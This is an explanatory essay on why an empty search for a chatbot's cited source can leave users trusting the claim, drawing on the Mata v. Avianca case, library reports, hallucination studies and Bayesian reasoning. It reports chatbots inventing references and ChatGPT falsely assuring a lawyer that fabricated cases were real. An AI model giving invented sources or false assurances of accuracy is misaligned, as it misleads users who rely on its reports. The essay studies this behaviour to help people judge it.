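# How failed verification can increase trust in an AI's unverifiable claims

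## What it means for a check to fail

AI chatbots answer questions with facts, figures and references that the person asking often can't confirm quickly. Someone who searches for one of these and finds nothing has to decide whether the chatbot made it up or they looked in the wrong place. The empty search may even leave them trusting the chatbot more than before.

In an invented example, a physiotherapy student asks a chatbot whether ice baths slow the healing of tendons. The chatbot says they do and cites a 1994 article in a small rehabilitation journal, with authors, volume and page numbers. The student can't find the article on Google Scholar or in the university library. She decides that the journal is probably too old and obscure to be online, and that she isn't good at searching anyway. She now thinks more highly of the chatbot, because it seems to her to draw on literature that Google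 doesn't have.

Librarians meet people in roughly this position. In Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia says her library estimates that ChatGPT now generates 15 percent of the reference questions it receives by email, some of which cite works or documents that do not exist. WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) reports the same problem. According to Gizmodo, Falls also suggested that people do not seem to believe librarians who tell them a record does not exist. This is only one librarian's impression, but it suggests that people can find reasons other than poor searching to dismiss a failed check, since in these cases a professional did the search.

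### Four ways a check can end

The check would have confirmed the chatbot's claim only if the student had found the article and the article contained what the chatbot attributed to it. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave the exact title of a real study on cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. Even when the source is real and the link works, the claim may not be in it. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025) compares 11,943 claims from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the YouTube videos it cited for them. Between 3.7 and 18.7 percent of the claims lacked support, depending on which AI model judged them. Outright contradictions were less common than claims that added a precise detail missing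 from the video or went further than the video did.

A contradiction is evidence against the claim, and a search for a missing article can produce one if the searcher knows where to look. Retraction Watch reported that a colleague of Waite, a librarian, could not locate two references from a paper on bowel surgery and mental health. Waite checked the journal issues in which the articles should have appeared and found different articles there. She then searched for the whole reference list, and 12 of the 14 items did not exist. Checking the journal issues gave Waite much stronger evidence than her colleague's failed search, because an issue has fixed contents and an article that is not among them was not in the issue. The student could do the same with her volume and page numbers. An archive of letters has no such contents page, which is why Falls told Scientific American that it is "much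 harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist."

The colleague had a null result, with no evidence for or against the claim. How much a null result means depends on coverage, the share of real items of a given kind that a particular search would find. The student's search was limited to two search boxes. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, faced the problem of coverage while counting invented citations in the output of open-weight models. The academic indexes in the study do not cover American case law, so failing to find a court opinion in them is uninformative. When CourtListener, a specialist legal database, could not match a legal citation, Naboulsi recorded it as unverifiable rather than fabricated. Even with such rules, the automatic lookup agreed with hand-checked labels only 46 percent of the time, partly because it could not distinguish nonexistent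 citations from those outside its databases.

Some researchers classify an item as fabricated when a search for it finds nothing. Topaz and colleagues count a reference as fabricated when four bibliographic indexes hold no matching title. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counts a web address as hallucinated when it fails to load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, has no copy. These sources cover so much that the inference is usually reasonable, but both papers concede that it could misclassify a real item.

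Finally, the check may never really happen, because the article is behind a paywall or the student cannot follow its statistics. The tool that Rao and colleagues built to check links labels an address "unknown" if it times out, requires payment or blocks automated visitors. Between 10 and 20 percent of links got this label, but when the researchers opened 600 of them in a real browser, 89 percent were live or merely blocked. Checking can also require expertise. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that two postgraduate students spent around ten hours on some 120 claims from ten chatbot answers, because they had to understand the cited papers first. Someone who gives up at a paywall has learned nothing about the claim, though the experience may feel much like searching and finding nothing.

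An unverifiable claim is one that a particular user cannot confirm or refute with the means they have. It may well be true, and someone else, such as a librarian, might easily settle it. Many claims reach users in a form that is awkward to check. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of chatbot conversations. Where users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9 percent of the chatbot's responses appealed to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, and 1.33 percent contained a written-out web address.

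Fabrication, by contrast, is defined by where the content came from. A model invents it and presents it as fact, as with the nonexistent court cases that lawyers cited in *Mata v. Avianca*. Fabrication is commonly called hallucination, and Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, stresses that it involves no intent to deceive.

### How a reference to nothing comes about

A language model trained to predict text easily learns that a reference contains surnames, a year, a title and a page range. Learning which of these belong together in a real reference is much harder, because that combination may occur only once in the training data or not at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a lower bound on the error rate for facts that follow no pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh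 from that training should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. When they asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles, all plausible and all wrong. Later training could teach a model to hold back, but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so tuning a model to score well on them rewards guessing. The resulting references can be wrong even when each part looks right. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) lists real-sounding surnames from the field recombined into a new team of authors, plausible venues attached to titles that never appeared in them, and titles that closely paraphrase real ones.

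With live web search, the system first sends out a query, and the model has the retrieved pages available as it writes, so it can copy a reference instead of composing one. On the research questions in HalluHard, this cut the rate of reference failures from 28.1 to 6.4 percent for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6 to 7.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Some failures remain because a search can miss the answer and the model can still write one. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the term "parametric leakage" for answers that come from a model's training and not from the retrieved pages, and Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails. Across ten search-enabled models and research agents, Rao and colleagues found that 3 to 13 percent of the cited web addresses had probably never existed. With search, a user will more often find the cited document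 but not the claim in it. Fan and colleagues found that, even with search on, the cited source did not support the content in 51.6 percent of cases for the GPT model and 29.5 percent for Claude.

How often anyone meets an invented reference depends on the model and on the request. Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models, without web search, 69 biomedical passages that each had one reference missing. Of all the responses, 55.4 percent were fabricated; for the five models released in 2026 the figure was 35.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2 percent, but it got there by declining 52.1 percent of the prompts, and among the references it did supply 21.3 percent were fabricated. (Fifty of the passages came from places where a published paper had itself carried a fabricated reference, so they may not resemble everyday requests.)

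A user who asks a model for references in order to check them may receive more false ones. In Naboulsi's experiments, requesting at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misattributed citation from 34 to 74 percent in models trained to act as assistants. The share fell in models trained only to predict text, which seldom cite anything. Naboulsi tested open models of modest size and makes no claim about the leading commercial ones.

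Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about obscure but real artworks and papers, and about ones they had made up. The models were more likely to abstain on the made-up items and to guess on the obscure ones. Obscure material is also what an ordinary search is most likely to miss. So fabrication is probably common in the cases where the student could sensibly think "it must be hard to find."

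### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's reported belief that a source is right or reliable. Reliance is acting on what the source says, however much the person reports trusting it. The student might doubt the article and still cite it because the essay is due at midnight. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure the two, makes the same distinction and notes that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described low trust in AI answers but high reliance on them. They described high trust in human experts but low reliance on them, rating the experts as more knowledgeable but finding them socially harder to approach.

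An experiment in which people keep using an answer after a search finds nothing has therefore measured their reliance on it, while their trust may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. "Trust" is also ambiguous, because the student could lose some confidence in the claim about ice baths while thinking as highly of the chatbot as before. Researchers have to choose which of the two a questionnaire will measure.

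### Three claims of different strength

Suppose the student rates how likely the claim about ice baths is to be true, from 0 to 100, and starts at 70. If she still answers 70 after the empty search, her trust has not fallen. If she drops to 40 and then climbs to 65 when the chatbot tells her that the journal was never digitised, her trust has recovered. Only if she ends above 70, say at 80, has the failed check increased her trust in the full sense.

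To show that trust doesn't fall, a researcher needs ratings from before and after the check, and enough participants to detect a modest drop. A small study may find no significant difference even if trust fell. The researcher also has to know how good the search was, because if its coverage was poor, participants are right to stay close to 70.

Measuring recovery requires a third rating, taken between the null result and the explanation. It also requires a comparison group that gets the null result but no explanation, because ratings may rise again on their own. A study that started measuring only after the failed search would record a gain of 25 points and could correctly report that the explanation raised trust, even though the student would still believe the claim less than she did at the outset.

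Showing that trust rose above its starting level requires the most evidence. Besides the early rating, the study needs random assignment to a group that makes no check, since ratings might rise merely because people spend longer with a topic. The researcher must also control what the search turns up, or the gain could come from something else participants read. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes tracking how people verify answers in controlled studies with planted errors, which at least lets the researcher know which claims are false and who checked. Conversation logs cannot establish a rise in trust because they do not record what users looked up elsewhere, and Biswas and Lin state that their labels capture visible acts, not private trust.

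### Two patterns that look similar

A user who never checks can trust the AI as much as the student does, but that trust doesn't come from a null result. Surveys of how many people check AI output measure this habit of not checking. In the logs that Biswas and Lin studied, users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7 percent of the exchanges where they were replying to something checkable, and otherwise carried on. Some of their questions were like "Are you sure?", which only sends the user back to the system that made the claim.

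In the other pattern, a search turns up false support, and the user trusts the claim more because of it. This can happen more easily now that invented references appear in the bibliographies of real papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references and put the number of non-existent ones at no fewer than 146,932 for 2025 alone. A student who searches for an invented title could find another author citing it, but this coincidence is probably rare for references. When Topaz and colleagues gave models the passages in which a fabricated reference had already appeared in print, the models generally invented a different one.

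## Why people blame their search and not the machine

The student with the missing article is hypothetical, but Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, gave a federal judge much the same excuses under oath. He was working on *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The airline argued that the passenger had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz wanted decisions holding that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, so he typed requests such as "show me more cases" into ChatGPT. It produced summaries and excerpts of several decisions that do not exist. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which came with a volume and page number in the Federal Reporter, the series that prints the published opinions of federal appeals courts.

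### The lawyer who could not find his case

Schwartz looked for the full text of "Varghese", could not find it, and stood by the case anyway without disclosing the failed search. Judge Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, could not tell from the testimony whether Schwartz searched before his first filing on 1 March 2023 or before a second one on 25 April.

On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases either. Schwartz testified that when he read this, he thought ChatGPT must be "finding that case somewhere". He added, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." He said it had never occurred to him that the case could be made up.

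These guesses fit the citation badly. A decision in the Federal Reporter is a published one, and an appeal does not normally remove it from the printed volumes. Anyone who opens the volume at the page given for "Varghese" finds a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*. Schwartz's search found nothing, but a slightly different check, like the one Waite made with her journal issues, would have contradicted the citation. He testified that he missed this because he took "F.3d", the abbreviation for the third series of the Federal Reporter, to mean "federal district, third department". Castel did not believe that a lawyer with some 30 years in practice would think so, and noted that Schwartz gave the right meaning later in the same hearing.

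Still, much in Schwartz's situation made it easy to suspect his search. He had never used ChatGPT, knew of it only from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". A search engine may return something irrelevant or out of date, but whatever it returns exists somewhere. On that assumption, if ChatGPT has a case that a legal database lacks, the database must be less complete.

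His database was in fact weak. The firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the large commercial services, and its subscription to Fastcase, a smaller one, gave limited access to federal cases. Poor coverage was therefore a sensible first explanation for an empty search. It explains less well why he did not check elsewhere, since he admitted knowing of free websites where a lawyer can enter a citation and read the decision.

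He had also always practised in state courts, and his own side's brief described him as "completely unfamiliar" with the federal bankruptcy question. Castel called the legal analysis in "Varghese" gibberish. The case begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint that an airline kept him off an overbooked flight. A specialist would probably have stopped at that confusion, but someone new to the subject may blame it on the difficulty of the law.

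Schwartz testified that he had found two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase. When part of a list turns up, the rest can look like gaps in the database. But he would have had to read the cases to check whether they supported his points, and according to Castel, nearly all the real authorities in the filing did not.

The excuse also passed to a colleague who had not searched at all. Peter LoDuca signed the filings because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. When the judge ordered him to produce the decisions, LoDuca left the job to Schwartz and then submitted what Schwartz gave him, which was a set of excerpts. His affidavit described them as "only what is made available by online database", without naming the database. He later explained that he took the excerpts to be the best Schwartz could find with the database he had, and that the possibility of bogus cases had "never crossed my mind".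 (ChatGPT had meanwhile assured Schwartz, when he asked, that the cases were real.)

Castel rejected part of this account, Schwartz's claim that until 4 May, when the court first threatened sanctions, he "still could not fathom" that ChatGPT could produce several fictitious cases. Castel called the claim highly dubious. By 4 May Schwartz had read Avianca's brief, had understood from two court orders that the judge could not find the cases, and had himself failed to find either "Varghese" or "Zicherman", a second decision that "Varghese" cites. Schwartz had also first sworn that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, then conceded that it had been his research. Castel concluded that Schwartz had known of facts making it highly probable that the two cases did not exist, and had deliberately avoided confirming it. He found bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, LoDuca and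 their firm together.

The best-documented example of someone explaining away a failed lookup comes from a man with a strong motive to appear fooled. He may have made up the explanation afterwards, but the ruling is also consistent with his having believed it in March and held on to it in April because the alternative was so embarrassing. The record shows that he relied on ChatGPT, because he filed the cases and defended them. It contains no measure of his trust at any point, and no sign that the failed lookup made him trust ChatGPT more than before.

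### Taking a chatbot for a search engine

An idea similar to Schwartz's "super search engine" also appears among people who know far more about computers. For *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students three open questions in autumn 2025: which hallucinations they had met, how they recognised them, and why models hallucinate. Fifty-two answered the last question. The largest group of answers concerned how models generate text, and over 40 percent of the comments in that group mentioned statistical prediction of the next word, which is roughly right. Other students thought the model looks things up in a database and makes something up when the answer is not there.

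This error is milder than Schwartz's because it allows for fabrication, but only where the database has gaps. A student who thinks this way could conclude that a chatbot giving a precise answer, down to the page numbers, must have found something. Shoufan and Esmaeil did not test whether students reason this way, but they warn that picturing a database leads students to underestimate the risk and to mistake invented content for a simple data error.

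A smaller group blamed their own prompts, thinking that hallucinations come from vague, incomplete or badly structured questions. Unlike the physiotherapy student, who doubts her searching and still believes in the article, a student who doubts his prompt accepts that the article is false. He keeps his good opinion of the chatbot, though, because he assumes a better prompt would have produced a real article.

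Many of these engineering students had concluded that a source was fake. Nearly a quarter of their 87 comments about types of error concerned wrong or non-existent sources, more than any other type. These comments are weak evidence of how often people reach this conclusion after an empty search, because the survey asked about hallucinations. A student who had blamed the library catalogue for a missing article would have had nothing to report. Shoufan and Esmaeil note that invented citations may also top the list because they are easy to check.

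The belief that a chatbot works like a search engine is also less mistaken than it was in 2023, because many chatbots now search the web. Someone who has seen a chatbot find obscure but real documents can reasonably suspect their own search when they can't find the next one it cites. However, a reference the chatbot retrieved and one it made up can look the same on the screen.

### Blaming the catalogue

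Librarians used to have good reason to distrust an empty search result. Emilia Marcyk of Michigan State University told WKAR that before ChatGPT she could be "relatively certain" that any citation she received existed somewhere, even if it was hard to get. When an item was hard to find, the usual cause was human error. *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem* (Ojala, 2026) describes an extreme case, an author called O. Uplavici who never existed. Someone who knew no Czech had mistaken the title of Jaroslav Hlava's 1887 paper on dysentery for its author's name, and the error was not corrected until 1938.

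In 2023, reference librarian Rebecca Schneider and her colleague Dave Grabarek searched for an invented article that a researcher had requested, supposedly published in the 1970s. Schneider describes the search in the Library of Virginia's *The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023). Grabarek could not find the article in the print or digital versions of the journal. Schneider tried JSTOR, a large archive of academic journals, and WorldCat, a global library catalogue. She then checked the endnotes of the supposed author's other books, while Grabarek searched printed indexes that she had not used since library school.

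The article was missing from the journal, but that did not prove it didn't exist, because a garbled reference can name the wrong issue or even the wrong journal. Schneider had once worked out that a reader who asked for "Chicago in Black and White" wanted Erik Larson's *The Devil in the White City*. So even a check that nearly contradicts a reference can be explained away, and in this line of work the explanation had usually been correct. Further searches did not settle the question. Schneider went back to the short web article where the researcher had found the reference, read it closely, and recognised the style of ChatGPT. Two of the three sources the web article listed did not exist.

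The web article carried no notice that a chatbot had written it, so the researcher could hardly have blamed one. Nor could readers who looked for books from a summer reading list in special editions of the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2025. A freelancer had produced the list with AI and had not checked it, but readers saw it as a newspaper's recommendations. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that people had been asking for non-existent books since late 2022 without realising that AI had invented them, and that the list made things worse. Sometimes the person searching learns that AI was the source only after several searches fail. In a post quoted by Futurism, a librarian describes looking up citations for a student and asking where they came from when the third search returned nothing. The student admitted that they were from Google's AI summary.

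People who know that a chatbot supplied the reference can still blame the archive. In December 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs a large historical archive, published a warning about invented archival references. Scientific American gives examples, including a "Journal of International Relief" and an "International Humanitarian Digital Repository". The ICRC's *Important notice* says that a missing reference "does not mean that the ICRC is withholding information." Instead, the citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or an AI may have made it up. The ICRC probably included the denial because it thought some readers might suspect it of withholding documents, but the notice does not report any such accusation.

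Whether the user blames herself, the catalogue or the archivist, she can still believe that the document exists, because each explanation accounts for her failure to find it. If she blames her own searching, she can ask a more skilled searcher for help. Suspicion of the archivist is the hardest to remove, because a user who thinks that the archive is hiding a file expects to be told that there is no such file.

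Sometimes a search does fail because the catalogue is incomplete. Doug McQuirter, the reference archivist at the Hagley Library, has noticed chatbots sending researchers to its collections. In *AI for Archival Research?*, McQuirter (2026) writes that the tools "over-promise on what is available", and that their results include both non-existent items and new material the library has not yet processed. A researcher who searches for either will find nothing. Only a member of staff could say which it was, and McQuirter invites researchers to ask.

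It is much harder to say how many library users believe the chatbot over the catalogue. The Library of Virginia's 15 percent estimate is a share of emailed questions and does not measure what the senders think after a search fails. Gizmodo attributed a remark about people disbelieving librarians to Sarah Falls, but this is weak evidence because the remark does not appear in the Scientific American article that Gizmodo was summarising.

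Slashdot's *Librarians Are Being Asked To Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, a summary of the 404 Media story, makes a stronger claim. It mentions a survey by the Library Freedom Project, an advocacy group, in which patrons reportedly trusted chatbots over librarians and grew defensive when told that a title was fictional. The group's own slides, *Using Stories from the Library Community to Build AI Policy* (Wilson, 2026), do not mention defensiveness. They present preliminary findings from 555 library workers, who named "unquestioning belief in AI summaries" and "hallucinated materials" among the effects they saw on patrons, but they give no counts for either. Most of these workers were hostile to AI, and the group campaigns against its uncritical adoption. A survey by SUNY Brockport researchers on requests for "ghost" articles, advertised in *Call for Participation* (Edwards, 2025), also recruited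 library staff rather than patrons.

Library staff also see an unrepresentative group of people, because those who find nothing, decide that the chatbot made it up and move on never write to a librarian. Gizmodo quotes one such person, who went to a bookshop for a plausible old French book about metaphor that ChatGPT had mentioned and found that it did not exist. It also quotes a local history site on the growing number of people who begin their research with a chatbot and then "wonder why they can't find anything at all to corroborate it," which shows that they are puzzled but not that they blame the archive.

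### The case for expecting the opposite

Fritz Heider's *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958) distinguished causes inside a person, such as ability and effort, from causes in the situation, such as luck or a difficult task. His work led to attribution theory, the study of how people assign causes. One of the best-supported findings in this field is the self-serving bias, which is that people tend to credit themselves when things go well and blame something else when they go badly. *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (2004), by Amy Mezulis and colleagues, pooled 266 studies and found that the bias was large on average but varied a good deal between groups. This is hard to reconcile with the physiotherapy student's story. A chatbot is easy to blame because it has no feelings to hurt and a reputation for making things up, so the bias would lead us to expect people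 to blame it rather than say "I'm bad at searching."

Part of the answer is that people often don't blame their own skill at searching. Schwartz's three guesses concerned the status of the case and access to it, not his own skill, and LoDuca's concerned the database. Blaming a database protects the user's self-esteem as well as blaming ChatGPT would, so the self-serving bias favors neither explanation. It counts only against explanations in which users doubt their own ability.

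A user may also have a stake in the chatbot being right. If she chose it, recommended it to friends and built half an essay on its answer, admitting that it made the answer up means admitting that she was fooled. In that position, the bias could lead her to protect the chatbot. Schwartz's conduct fits this reading. While his filing still depended on the cases, he suspected his search. After the court had threatened sanctions and the cases could no longer be defended, he wrote of "a major flaw with the search aspects" of ChatGPT and complained that it had assured him of its reliability. By then, blaming ChatGPT helped him. One man's shifting testimony is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is a reason to ask what a user would lose by admitting a fabrication.

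Researchers also disagree about what causes the bias. In *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality* (1975), Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued that much of it might come from people's expectations rather than a need to protect their pride. People usually expect to succeed, so they credit their own effort when they do and look for something unusual that got in the way when they fail. If expectation drives the pattern, how people explain an empty search depends on what they expected. A confident researcher who seldom fails to find an article will look for something odd about the reference. The student expects to search badly and expects the chatbot to know a lot, so a failed search doesn't surprise her and she puts it down to her own lack of skill.

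Many people expect to search badly. Constance Mellon, in *Library Anxiety* (1986), studied the journals that university students kept while learning to do library research, and reported that 75 to 85 percent of them described their first reaction in terms of fear. They tended to think that other students knew how to use the library, that their own incompetence was shameful, and that asking a question would expose it. Donald Norman, in *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), wrote that people who struggle with a badly designed device often blame themselves, particularly if they think everyone else can work it. Both accounts predate chatbots by decades, but a student searching alone for a nonexistent article that a chatbot cited is in a similar position, because they can't see that nobody else can find it either.

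Harold Kelley proposed in the late 1960s that people infer a cause by comparing cases. They consider whether others get the same result, whether they themselves get it every time, and whether it happens only with this particular thing. If the student learned that three classmates had also found nothing, and she could easily find other articles from the same journal, it would be clear that the trouble lay with this reference. With a single failed search, she has nothing to compare. The librarian in the Futurism post had several searches to compare, and became suspicious at the third empty result. Kelley also proposed that people give any one cause less weight when other plausible causes are present, which he called discounting. The journal's age, its obscurity and a poor search tool are all plausible causes of a failed search, and each makes people suspect the chatbot less.

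In experiments, people have blamed both computers and themselves for bad outcomes. In Youngme Moon's *Don't Blame the Computer* (2003), people who made purchase decisions with a computer's help took credit for good outcomes and blamed the computer for bad ones, as the self-serving bias predicts. Those who had earlier told the computer personal things were more willing to credit it for a good outcome and accept responsibility for a bad one. *Are Computers Scapegoats?* (1998), by Moon and Clifford Nass, found that people blamed a computer less for failure when its manner resembled their own personality. People now tell chatbots a great deal about themselves, and chatbots often adopt the user's tone, so the conditions that reduced blame in these experiments may now be common. However, the computers of 2003 were far simpler, and Moon's participants knew when the outcome was bad, whereas a user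 whose search finds nothing doesn't know whether the AI was wrong.

This work suggests that a user will blame the machine when she is confident in her searching, knows that chatbots invent references, and would lose little if the answer were wrong. She is more likely to suspect her search when she feels she doesn't know enough, when the item would be hard to find anyway, or when she would lose something by giving up the claim. The participants in these studies were not explaining why a search for a chatbot's claim found nothing, so the prediction still needs a direct test.

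### How readily people invent a reason

"The journal was never digitised" is an auxiliary hypothesis, a side assumption that people can blame for a failed prediction while keeping their main belief. Philosophers of science have long pointed out that a scientist can save almost any theory this way. *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data* (Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado, 2024) examines how often ordinary people do it.

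They began by repeating an old study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read a sketch of a student called Tom W., which a psychologist had written when Tom was at school, using tests "of uncertain validity". It described Tom as intelligent, tidy, fond of science fiction and rather cold towards other people. Participants ranked nine fields of graduate study by how likely he was to be in each. They then learned that Tom was training to teach disabled children, and wrote down a theory to reconcile this with the sketch. The easiest explanation was that the sketch was wrong, and the instructions had hinted at this by describing the tests as uncertain.

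Of the 119 participants whose answers counted, only 8 percent questioned the sketch, while 75 percent invented something new about Tom, for instance that he had had a hard time growing up and wanted to help other children. The same participants also read a story about a social situation and one about the physical world. Across the three stories, 37 percent of responses doubted the original report and 52 percent added an assumption to explain the conflict. The rest mostly expressed surprise and did not resolve the conflict.

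The second experiment made it even easier to reject one of the sources. In one scenario, an anonymous post on a political blog accuses a candidate of corruption, and then a respected news outlet refutes it with named evidence. Other scenarios dealt with a criminal trial, business plans and a scientific finding, and the researchers varied whether the first source, the second, both or neither looked credible. Participants still invented an auxiliary hypothesis in 27 percent of cases. The share was highest, at 38 percent, when a weak source came first and a strong one contradicted it, even though rejecting the first report would seem most natural in that case. But that was only 11 of the 29 participants, compared with six or seven in each of the other conditions, and the effect of credibility was not statistically reliable.

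These participants had a harder task than the student, because they had to reconcile a report with a fact or a rival report, and she has found nothing that contradicts the chatbot's answer. If people will invent a difficult childhood for Tom W. to keep a dubious sketch, they should find it easy to assume that a digital copy is missing. But the experimenters asked for an explanation, and people who are asked to connect two things usually do. Without that request, some participants might have dropped the sketch. Their inventions were also not always unreasonable, since a tidy, aloof young man can become a special-needs teacher, and the sketch only made that unlikely. Whether it is sensible to save a claim by adding an assumption depends on how probable the assumption was to begin with.

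The subject of the story also mattered. 8 percent of participants doubted the report about Tom's personality, compared with 42 percent for the social story and 60 percent for the one about the physical world. Papakonstantinou and colleagues suggest that people defend beliefs about physical things less because those beliefs aren't part of their sense of who they are. Whether a 1994 article exists is a very impersonal question, so this evidence suggests that many people would be willing to say the reference is wrong. But 35 percent of the responses to the physical story still contained an invented explanation, even though those participants had been told outright what had really happened.

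## What an empty search should do to belief

The physiotherapy student's excuse, that the journal is too old and obscure to be online, could well be true. How much of her confidence it justifies depends on how often a search like hers misses articles that exist. We can work this out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, apply the rule to missing evidence in a form that uses odds. For the student's article it looks like this:

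P(real | null) / P(fabricated | null) = [P(real) / P(fabricated)] × [P(null | real) / P(null | fabricated)]

The bar means "given", so P(null | real) is the chance that her search finds nothing if the article exists. The first bracket is her odds before the search. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of an empty search for a real article divided by the chance for an invented one. A ratio below 1 should lower her belief, a ratio of 1 should leave it unchanged, and a ratio above 1 should raise it.

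The student has considered only the numerator of that ratio. She may be right that a real article in an obscure journal probably wouldn't turn up, but an invented one wouldn't either.

Suppose she starts out 90 percent sure that the article exists, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that a search never finds an invented article. If her search misses 5 percent of real articles of this kind, an empty result lowers the odds to 0.45 to 1 and her belief to 31 percent. If it misses half of them, her belief falls to 82 percent, and if it misses 90 percent, to 89 percent. So an empty search can be a good reason to give up on the article or almost no reason, depending on how often the search misses real ones.

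If the search would miss every such article, her belief should stay at 0.90. Young and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell's china teapot, supposedly orbiting the sun and too small for anyone on Earth to detect. We would see nothing whether or not it was there, so seeing nothing is not evidence either way. For the same reason, if the student learns for certain that nobody has digitised the journal, her belief can return to 0.90, but the explanation gives her no reason to go higher.

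These figures are about whether the article exists. Her belief about ice baths should move less, because a chatbot can invent a source for something true. Say she thinks the claim is 75 percent likely if the article is real and 25 percent likely if it isn't. Her belief in the claim then starts at 70 percent, and an empty search that misses only 5 percent of real articles should lower it to about 41 percent.

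### How much a search covers

Since John Locke, textbooks have listed the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. This is the argument that something is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, replied that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compared the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has disproved them with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects. The second can be a good argument if the trials would have revealed side effects. The important quantity in their formula is the test's sensitivity, the chance that it detects what is there, which for a literature search is its coverage.

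A railway timetable has nearly perfect coverage, so if it doesn't list Hatfield as a stop for the 13:00 from King's Cross, the train doesn't stop there. Hahn and colleagues call a source like this epistemically closed, and they argue that closure comes in degrees. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* builds on a similar idea from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who asks when someone can fairly say "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now." That depends on whether anyone would have reported the thing and whether the report would have reached that person.

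A search can miss an article because the databases don't hold it or because the queries don't bring it up. Suppose Google Scholar and the university library between them hold 80 percent of articles from small journals of the 1990s, and the student's queries bring up 90 percent of what they hold. Her search then covers 72 percent of those articles. She can improve her queries, but no query will find an article that neither source holds. The coverage figure also has to be for articles like the one she is looking for. Google Scholar covers recent research much better than it covers a defunct rehabilitation journal, so using the general figure would make her null result look like stronger evidence than it is.

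Hahn and colleagues asked 72 Cardiff undergraduates to rate such arguments from 0 to 10. When a library's electronic catalogue did not say that a book was on the shelf, participants gave the conclusion that it wasn't there a mean rating of only 4.0. They gave a higher mean rating, 6.16, to the conclusion that a book was there when the catalogue did not say it was missing. Only about 18 people rated each version, and the question was whether a book was on the shelf, not whether it existed. Still, the result suggests that people don't assume a catalogue is complete, as they might with a timetable, and for many catalogues they're right.

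Failing to find something can be evidence that it doesn't exist, despite the well-known slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), Elliott Sober considers biologists who look for a fossil intermediate between two species and don't find one. If they would probably have missed it even if it had existed, their failure still counts against its existence, but only very slightly. The student's 0.89 is a case of this kind.

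### When the searcher may be at fault

So far the miss rate has been a known number, but the student doesn't know how good she is at searching. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that she searches well and misses 5 percent of real articles like this one, and a 30 percent chance that she searches badly and misses 80 percent. Her overall miss rate is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.275. After an empty search, her belief that the article exists should fall from 0.90 to 0.71.

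Her belief that she searches well should fall too, and by more. A good searcher would come up empty 14.5 percent of the time, mostly because the article might be invented, compared with 82 percent for a bad searcher. One failed search should therefore lower her belief that she searches well from 0.70 to 0.29.

| What has happened | Belief that the article exists | Belief that she searches well |
|---|---|---|
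| Nothing yet | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Her search finds nothing | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| She searches again and finds nothing | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| A librarian searches instead of her second try and finds nothing | 0.11 | 0.64 |

On these assumptions, she can reasonably conclude that she is bad at searching. But the failed search should also lower her belief in the article, so she would be wrong to keep it at 0.90.

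A second failed search by the same person adds little evidence. Her belief in the article drops only to 0.64, because whatever spoiled her first search probably spoiled her second. If two different people of unknown skill had each searched and failed, the attempts would be independent and belief would drop to 0.40. If she types the same words into the same search box, her belief should stay above 0.64.

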